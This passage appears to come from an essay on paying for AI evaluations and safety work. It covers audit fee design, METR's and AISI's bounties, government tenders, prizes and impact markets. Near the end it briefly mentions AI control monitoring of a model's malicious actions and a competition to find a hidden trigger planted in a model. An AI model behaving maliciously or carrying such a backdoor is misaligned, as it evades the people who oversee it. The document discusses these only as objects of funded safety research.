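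The team also tested more frequent government inspections, roughly doubling them from two to four a year, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report for one of the study's funders. Inspectors cited more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers suggest that several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

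The Gujarat experiment is a good model for the parts of AI auditing that another team can repeat, such as re-running a developer's tests or checking whether a required approval exists. It is a weaker model for an open-ended search for dangerous capabilities, because there is no standard instrument for repeating one. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, enough to make random assignment meaningful.

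### Paying for the audit and paying for the answer

A buyer can pay an auditor for doing the work without paying more for one conclusion than for another. US rules bar a listed company's auditor from taking contingent fees from the company, meaning fees whose payment or amount depends on the result of the work. Otherwise a company could offer more for a clean opinion than for a critical one.

The rule P = F + bC doesn't depend on the conclusion, but it can still favour one answer in practice. Suppose confirming and documenting a dangerous capability takes an extra 40 of work. Under a fixed price, the evaluator loses 40 by finding such a capability, and with b at 0.5 it loses 20. The buyer can remove this small penalty for bad news by paying for follow-up work separately. If a developer can refuse a report because it dislikes the findings, the whole payment becomes contingent on those findings,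 so acceptance should depend on things such as whether the report covers the agreed scope and includes complete logs.

Accuracy pay like Gujarat's is harder to classify. The amount depends on the auditor's results, but only through their agreement with a second measurement, and auditors lost money for errors in either direction. A penalty only for missed dangers would be less neutral, because an evaluator could protect itself by reporting every doubtful case as dangerous. To prevent this, the contract could require a demonstration for each positive finding or also penalise false alarms.

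Brundage and colleagues agree that payment for an AI audit should not depend on its results, but argue that this rule is not enough because an auditor may still expect favourable findings to bring more work or continued access. They want auditors to have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, and to avoid relying on one client for a material part of their revenue. Other fields often cap one client's share at 10 or 15% of annual fees. An auditor whose clients all pay the same amount would need at least seven to stay below 15%, which is difficult when there are so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher cap, or that auditors may need clients other than frontier developers.

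They also propose waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, public disclosure of financial ties, and an oversight body that could inspect auditors' work and withdraw their credentials. They would standardize contract terms to make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor. Many experts own shares in AI companies, so the proposal would bar only lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company under audit and let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. This is a compromise, since a stricter rule might leave too few experts to do the audits.

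### Fees that depend on the buyer's judgement

An award fee is another way to reward quality that nobody can prove in court. The contract sets aside a sum, and the buyer's own officials decide afterwards how much of it the supplier has earned. They can consider things that no formula could measure, such as whether a team investigated an odd result or stopped at the first explanation.

US defence contracts show how easily such judgements can stop affecting what suppliers are paid. In 2005 GAO reported that, on the contracts GAO studied, the defence department had paid an estimated $8 billion in award fees regardless of whether the programmes met their goals. Suppliers received 90% of the available fee on the median contract. On about half of the contracts, officials gave suppliers another chance to earn fees they had missed. GAO found that the department often did not tie the fees to results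 such as cost, schedule and working equipment.

If an evaluator expects 90% of an award fee of 50 whatever it does, excellent work can earn it at most 5 more. A developer could also be too strict with an evaluator that embarrassed it, and the award fee would then work like a contingent fee. People with no stake in the finding should therefore decide the award. The contract could also require the buyer to spend the whole 50, putting whatever the evaluator doesn't earn towards a re-check by someone else. The buyer would then have no financial reason to give a low mark.

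### The case for and against a pooled fund

Under Gujarat's central pool, plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, an opinion article (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), proposes something similar for AI. Developers would contribute, for example, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. The article estimates this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. A $10 million contribution would buy about 28 evaluations at $350,000 each.

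A fund would weaken the link between a favourable report and the next contract. It could also do things that separate buyers find difficult. If it paid for most evaluations, it would notice when a supplier billed the same test suite or hours to several jobs. It could spread the cost of re-checks over many contracts and build up the cost and quality records that the formal models require.

But the money would still come from the developers. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked the assessors could stop paying, and each company would be better off if its rivals paid instead. A compulsory levy would avoid both problems but would require a law. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that pooling resources among competitors may raise antitrust concerns, which is one reason they want an independent administrator. They also say that funding is not enough without professional rules, access,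 and protection for assessors who report interference.

If a single fund favoured one method of evaluation, teams with other methods might disappear, and every developer's models could share the same undetected weakness. The fund would also have to set prices without knowing the true cost of an evaluation. The Gujarat researchers based their fee on the regulator's schedule of sampling charges, but no such schedule exists for AI evaluations. The fund could use bids or one of the menus described earlier, but choosing the lowest bidder would bring back the pressure to skimp.

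Brundage and colleagues discuss paying auditors through regulator-run pools and industry levies, or having insurers or large customers that use AI in high-risk work pay them. They think insurers deserve particular attention, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. They do not recommend any one model, since there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform, but they call for progress by the end of 2026 in moving away from payment by the audited company.

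The developer still controls access under all of these arrangements. If only one or two teams can perform a particular test, the fund has few candidates for random assignment, and the developer can block the assignment by denying them access.

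## How funders have priced AI safety work

Funders have bought most AI safety work through grants and tenders, but a few have posted prices for finished pieces of work. The closest real case to an adjustable outcome price is a bounty that METR ran until November 2024. It paid for test tasks, the exercises evaluators use to find out what an AI agent can do on its own. A task is a smaller purchase than a full evaluation, and it is easier to check because the buyer can run it before paying.

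### What METR's bounty paid for

METR's *Bounty* sets out the terms of February 2024. METR wanted tasks that would take a human professional more than two hours, including some that would take more than 20. It paid $200 for a detailed specification it was excited about. If METR turned someone's idea into a specification, that person got a one in ten chance of $200, or $20 on average. For a working task, METR paid three times the estimated cost of having a human complete it, plus a percentage bonus for other qualities, such as relevance to a serious threat, novelty and ease of setup.

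METR's example was a task that would take a software engineer ten hours at $100 an hour. The human cost is $1,000, so the base price is $3,000, and a bonus of 50% would raise it to $4,500. In symbols, the rule was

P = 3 × w × H × (1 + m)

Here w is the professional's hourly pay, H is the hours the task takes to complete, and m is the bonus. The cost of building the task, which corresponds to C in the rule P = F + bC, does not appear in the formula. METR told builders the price when it approved their specification, so builders kept any savings from finishing quickly and bore any overrun.

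Under later terms, METR paid a baseline of $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task, with a bonus of up to 50%. This left the baseline unchanged for tasks requiring an engineer at $100 an hour, but cut it from $600 to $300 per hour for those requiring a specialist at $200 an hour. METR based the price on hours because difficult tasks take more effort to develop and reveal more about an agent's abilities, so a task's length was a rough proxy for both its cost and its value.

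It was a better guide to some tasks than to others. The builder also had to have someone else attempt the task to check that it worked. The three invented tasks below show what the price rewards if all labour costs $100 an hour and one test run is enough.

| Task | Hours to complete | Hours to build | Payment | Cost of building and testing | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, quick to build | 10 | 10 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
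| Long, slow to build | 10 | 30 | $3,000 | $4,000 | −$1,000 |
| Short, slow to build | 3 | 30 | $900 | $3,300 | −$2,400 |

At these rates, a builder breaks even when building a task takes twice as long as completing it. The price favours long tasks that are simple to set up, such as writing software from a clear description. It discourages short tests inside an elaborate simulated network, even if they would reveal more about a dangerous capability. The builder of the last task in the table would still lose money with a 50% bonus.

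A builder could also make a task longer with little extra work, and the later terms addressed several ways of doing this. METR did not count time spent waiting for a computer, such as an hour while a model trains. It paid the full rate for the first occurrence of a repeated step and might pay less for the rest. It might also pay less for steps that nobody had shown to work.

### When the builder reports the hours

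Under the later terms, METR set the number of hours at its discretion, using the builder's test run, its own, or both. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes the weakness of this arrangement. It is by a builder who sold METR one task for HCAST, one of the task collections METR used to measure how long a task AI models can complete. He had to recruit and manage his own tester, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. He writes that he was honest and trusted his tester, but that the incentive to exaggerate bothered him.

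The rule gave builders a strong incentive to add testing hours. If a tester costs $100 an hour, each extra hour costs the builder $100 and raises the payment by $300. For this cost, the rule works like a reimbursed share of 3, whereas even a cost-plus contract has a share of only 1. The builder profits from a slow tester even when the hours are genuine, and profits more by reporting hours that nobody worked.

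Suppose a task takes ten hours and the builder reports 15. The payment rises from $3,000 to $4,500. If METR rejects the task and pays nothing when it discovers the exaggeration, the builder still earns more on average by exaggerating if the chance of discovery is below one in three. The February terms were less exposed to this because METR fixed the price before the test run, so a slow tester could not raise it afterwards. But builders could still exaggerate in their specifications, where METR asked them to include their own time and cost estimates, as METR's *Specification* explains.

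METR required a good deal of evidence about the test runs. The tester could not be the task's author and could know only the instructions an AI agent would receive. Testers had to log their progress at regular intervals, for example every half hour, stop the clock during breaks and, for programming tasks, record the state of their code. Builders also had to supply a step-by-step solution, a scoring guide and at least five examples of finished work at different levels. These requirements make it hard to invent a run, but they do less to stop a tester from working slowly, and METR let the builder and the tester divide the bounty as they liked. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly once the plants no longer chose them. METR could have assigned testers in the same way, though that would have been more work.

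There is no evidence that builders cheated, but the contributor noticed that METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of his task and ten for the hard version. At $300 an hour, the easy version would have been worth $5,400 and the hard one $3,000, which suggests how noisy such estimates can be. When he repeated METR's analysis without the tasks whose lengths were estimated, the trend hardly changed. He thinks METR may have corrected for bias, or most of these tasks may have been too hard for any AI model, so errors in their length made little difference. Either way, a buyer who pays by the hour would not be protected from inaccurate estimates.

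Measuring the hours independently is expensive. In a reply to the contributor, one of the METR researchers behind the study wrote that METR had already spent over $150,000 timing people as they attempted tasks. The bounty had paid builders over $100,000 by the time it closed, according to METR's *Introduction*. METR needed those measurements for its research anyway, but a buyer who made them only to set a price could easily spend as much on measuring as on the tasks.

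METR stopped accepting submissions in November 2024. METR's *Pausing the Bounty* describes the pause as indefinite and gives no reason for it. It says METR still wants ideas and would like to hire people to develop tasks under contract. The pause is not evidence that the price was wrong, because METR may have found that it could get better tasks by supervising the work, or it may have had enough tasks already.

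### AISI's bounty and grants

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, ran a bounty in late 2024 whose price depended on development time. It wanted tests of whether AI agents can act dangerously on their own, such as by copying themselves across the internet. It also wanted scaffolds to help it draw out a model's full abilities. Applicants first submitted a design. Applicants chosen to build an evaluation received £2,000 for computing, and AISI paid the bounty only for finished work that met its criteria.

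AISI said the bounty would depend on the development time required and how well the work met the judging criteria. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per development hour, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, and offered more for exceptional work. The low ends of the two ranges correspond to 30 hours of work, and the high ends to 75.

Suppose two builders build the same task, which would take a professional ten hours to complete. One spends 20 hours on it and the other spends 60. METR would have paid each of them $3,000. If AISI counted the hours each builder worked, it would pay the faster one £2,000 to £4,000 and the slower one £6,000 to £12,000. A builder whose time costs £75 an hour would profit from every extra hour it could persuade AISI to accept.

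"Development time required" can also mean the time a competent builder should need. If AISI estimated that time itself, both builders would receive the same sum, and neither would gain by working slowly or exaggerating their hours. The announcement does not specify which meaning AISI intended or how it would check hours. AISI may have based its price on observed cost or on an estimate of true cost, and the price would be adjustable only if it was based on observed cost.

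AISI based its grants of the same period on applicants' budgets. Researchers could apply for up to £200,000 to study how society can withstand the risks of AI, according to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024). They submitted a rough budget with their application and a detailed one if they reached the final panel. The grants normally covered 80% of the full economic cost of subcontracts, which includes a share of overheads, so the remaining 20% had to come from elsewhere.

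The funder did not make payment depend on a successful result, although the arrangement looks like P = F + bC with b at 0.8 and F at zero. The reward for good work was a better chance at a larger grant in a second phase, since AISI expected the first phase's results to guide those decisions.

### Public tenders

AISI has also bought evaluation work by tender, and the notices give more detail on how it chose suppliers than on how it paid them. The largest is *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), published by DSIT, AISI's parent department. Rethink Priorities UK won the contract in July 2025, with a total value of £5 million against an initial estimate of £2.5 million. Both figures date from the award, so the difference is not a cost overrun.

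DSIT scored bids out of 100, with 70 points for quality, 20 for price and 10 for social value. If price points were inversely proportional to the bid, the lowest bidder would receive 20 and a bidder who charged 25% more would receive 16, a gap that four extra quality points would close. Weights like these make an auction less likely to pick the supplier who plans to do the least work, provided that the judges can recognise quality in a proposal.

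Eighteen suppliers submitted tenders, 13 of them small or medium-sized firms. This is far more competition than one would expect from the short list of evaluators working with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the contract covered research and evaluations in general, so a buyer who needs one specialised test might still find only one or two of those suppliers able to do it.

AISI ran a different kind of competition, *LLM Benchmarking (Chem)*, for a set of chemistry tests for language models. Price was the only award criterion, and AISI promised detailed guidance for each deliverable. Choosing on price alone makes more sense here because the buyer has specified the work, as a developer can when it asks an outsider to re-run the developer's tests. The supplier probably received a fixed price, though the award criterion alone does not prove it.

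AISI (2025) records a £2.3 million contract, running from October 2024 to March 2025, to administer a fund for buying outside evaluations. AISI's *Justification* concerns an outside review of AISI's own risk assessment methods, for which AISI considered offers ranging from £63,543 to £64,000. Neither notice links payment to the supplier's costs.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, put out a larger tender in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives its value as €9.08 million, divided into six lots. European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the tender notice, assigns five of the lots to particular risks:

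- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyber attacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks

The sixth covers software and cloud support for testing AI agents. For each of the five risks, the contractor would run workshops with the AI Office, build evaluations that stay private to the Commission, write a standard procedure for assessing risk, and brief officials regularly. It would also do complex work on demand, such as studying how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

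FAR.AI reports in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that the consortium it leads, which includes SecureBio and SaferAI, won the first lot. Technopolis Group is working on sociotechnical risks, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office*. The tender includes jobs that suit different kinds of pricing. The Commission could agree a fixed sum for a reporting template before work starts, but hardly for a study it has not yet thought of. On-demand work needs an agreed rate or a separate quotation for each order, and the notice does not specify which the Commission uses.

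The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has chosen a similarly flexible arrangement. Signature Science, a scientific consulting firm, reports that the centre selected it for a basic ordering agreement, which sets terms for future orders without committing the agency to buy anything.

Some of the best-known assessments have had no price. By November 2025 METR had reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage work, and had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Unlike Accenture, METR takes no payment from developers for such work, so developers don't learn what it would cost to buy. Europe still had no settled rule on evaluators' independence in June 2026, when the AI Office used the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) to invite experts to advise on the requirements.

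### Which prices moved with cost

None of these buyers has documented an outcome price that rose or fell with the supplier's total observed cost. METR's later terms came close, because the price depended on the hours of the test run, which were part of the builder's cost. But METR used those hours to measure the task's difficulty and paid three times what they might cost. AISI's bounty would qualify if AISI counted the hours that builders reported.

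| Purchase | What set the payment | Type | Moved with observed delivery cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's bounty, February 2024 | Estimated cost of completing the task, plus a bonus | Fixed price on delivery | No |
| METR's bounty, later terms | Assessed hours to complete the task, plus a bonus | Outcome-based | Only through the test run |
| AISI's bounty | Development time and judged success, plus £2,000 for computing | Mixed | Possibly |
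| AISI's grants | Approved budget, with subcontracts at 80% | Cost-based | With budgeted cost; no payment for results |
| AISI's chemistry tests | Price competition for set deliverables | Probably fixed price | Not documented |
| DSIT's evaluation partner | Tender worth up to £5 million | Not documented | Not documented |
| European Commission's tender | Deliverables and on-demand work | Not documented | Not documented |

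The record therefore does not test the theory, but METR's experience offers a practical lesson. METR had to price many different tasks, and it measured something about the product instead of asking for the builder's accounts. This meant it didn't need to audit time spent on building, but builders could now be tempted to exaggerate whatever it measured.

### The proposals of 2026

Several writers argued in 2026 that funders should pay for far more safety work after it is done. They call this pull funding, as opposed to push funding such as grants. One reason was that so much money was about to arrive from the founders and employees of AI companies that a few dozen grantmakers would struggle to distribute it. A prize or purchase commitment needs careful design at the start, but after that the funder doesn't have to pick the recipients.

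The proposals differ in what they would buy. Under one version of an advance market commitment, donors would subsidise the first purchases of any tool that met a published specification. Candidate tools include systems for third-party audits, software for interpreting models' inner workings, and secure computing clusters. Another proposal is a prize of $100 million or more for a single hard target. For smaller results, such as reproducing a paper's central claim or building a working benchmark, funders could maintain an open list of bounties of $50,000 to $500,000.

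Delaney's *AI safety prizes* gives the case for prizes and its limits. The funder pays only for work that succeeded. Applicants often know things about their own prospects that they cannot prove to a grantmaker, and a prize lets them act on that knowledge. A famous prize also attracts more effort than its money alone would. Prizes work best when nobody can predict who will succeed and judges can easily verify a solution.

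If the winner is predictable, a prize is an expensive way to fund work. Suppose a piece of work costs 300 (in thousands of dollars, as before) and five equally good teams compete for one prize. Each needs a prize of 1,500 to break even on average, and together they spend 1,500 to produce one winning result. A funder who knew the right team could have given it 300. Delaney lists this duplication as a drawback of prizes, and adds that rivals have reason to hide useful early results. Many small teams could not afford to enter. Delaney suggests combining prizes with some advance funding, and paying for partial results that teams agree to share.

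Delaney also argues that funders with high investment returns should prefer to pay later. A reader replied that paying later helps the funder only if it expects a higher return than the people doing the work. If both can double their money in a year, a team values £1 million now as much as £2 million in a year, so the funder saves nothing by delaying.

The main objection is that a funder may be unable to specify what it wants to buy. Delaney is most hopeful about hardware for verifying how data centres use their computing power, because engineers can describe in detail what they need. A funder could promise to buy a set number of devices that let a data centre run models but not train them. But Delaney doubts that anyone can describe a solution to the alignment problem, or even to a narrow part of it, well enough to pay on technical criteria.

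Other fields fall between these cases. In AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to, a prize could require a weak supervising model to catch a minimum share of a stronger model's malicious actions using a fixed amount of computing. Interpretability also offers some clear targets. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 competition to find the hidden trigger for a secret behaviour planted in a model. The organisers knew the answer, as a buyer does when it plants faults to test an evaluator. However, Delaney warns that interpretability research may change direction within a year and make a narrowly drawn prize irrelevant. Delaney also considers policy work a poor fit because its quality is so subjective.

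Audit tools are a better target than dangerous-capability evaluations, since a buyer can try them on cases where it already knows the answer.

Funders could use judges where they cannot write a specification. Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, paid only if a varied panel of safety researchers agreed that alignment was solved, but thinks a single final prize would suit a field that advances in small steps badly. A reader suggests having juries decide who did most to make things go well in each year from 2027, with each year judged ten times over the following decade. At $10 million per judgment, ten years of work would cost $1 billion. Later juries would know more, but a team would have to guess what an unknown jury will value in ten years.

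None of these proposals adjusts the payment for cost. Prizes and bounties pay a stated sum, and an advance market commitment usually pays a stated price per unit, so b is zero in each case. Their advocates want payment to depend on the value of the result.

### Value, cost and impact markets

Manifund (2025), a nonprofit platform that mostly funds AI safety projects, is one source of the complaint about paying by cost. In a talk, its head estimated that AI safety spending is roughly $100 million to $500 million a year, mostly in grants. He objected that funders base grants on a project's costs instead of its value, attach restrictions and take a long time to decide.

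Suppose two evaluations each cost 300, but only one is likely to change a developer's decision to release a model. A grantmaker who pays according to budget gives both teams 300, so neither team has a financial reason to propose the more useful work. An adjustable outcome price also pays a supplier with the same costs the same sum for either evaluation, so the buyer still has to decide which one to order.

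Paying by value would reward the better choice if the buyer could recognise it. But even a modest share of a high value can be several times the cost of the work, as with the foundation in the earlier example that pays a fixed fraction of value. The excess may be well spent when it draws new teams into the field, but when only one team can do the work, it is mostly information rent.

Manifund tried to build an impact market, in which investors pay for a project at the start and receive a claim on whatever a larger funder later decides the results were worth. For example, an investor might advance an evaluator 300 in return for all of a later payment. If the investor estimates a 60% chance of receiving 600 and a 40% chance of receiving nothing, the claim is worth 360 on average. The evaluator can pay its staff in the meantime, and the investor takes on the risk of receiving nothing, which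 a small nonprofit could not bear.

The arrangement shifts some of the difficulties of outcome pricing without removing them. An evaluator that has sold its whole claim earns nothing more by being careful, so it should keep part of the claim or the investor should monitor it closely. The final funder can also save money by paying little once the work is done, and investors who fear this will pay less at the start. An evaluation that finds no problems is still hard to judge unless later evidence has appeared.

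Manifund began with a small round of forecasting projects, organised with the writer Scott Alexander. After investors had bought their claims, the organisers had little to do for six months while the projects ran. During that time a donor offered money for regranting, in which selected individuals give away a budget on a funder's behalf, and Manifund shifted most of its attention to regranting and ordinary grants.

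Its organisers had hoped that small trials would prove the idea. They now think a small market is not worth the complication, because few people have the skill to judge early projects as an investor would, and coordinating everyone takes too much work. They think language models may reduce the cost of valuing projects. They still regard impact markets as the best method known for coordinating giving on a large scale, but the trials have not shown this, and nobody signed up when Manifund's head offered a conference session on the subject.

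Manifund now suggests that many founders set up ordinary companies instead. Small funders could then buy shares, and large ones could pay the company through prizes or purchase commitments, under corporate law that investors already understand. Much AI safety work takes place in nonprofits such as METR, which cannot sell shares, so Manifund also plans to demonstrate impact markets with pretend money. It hopes that published estimates of the value of past work will persuade donors to use real money later.
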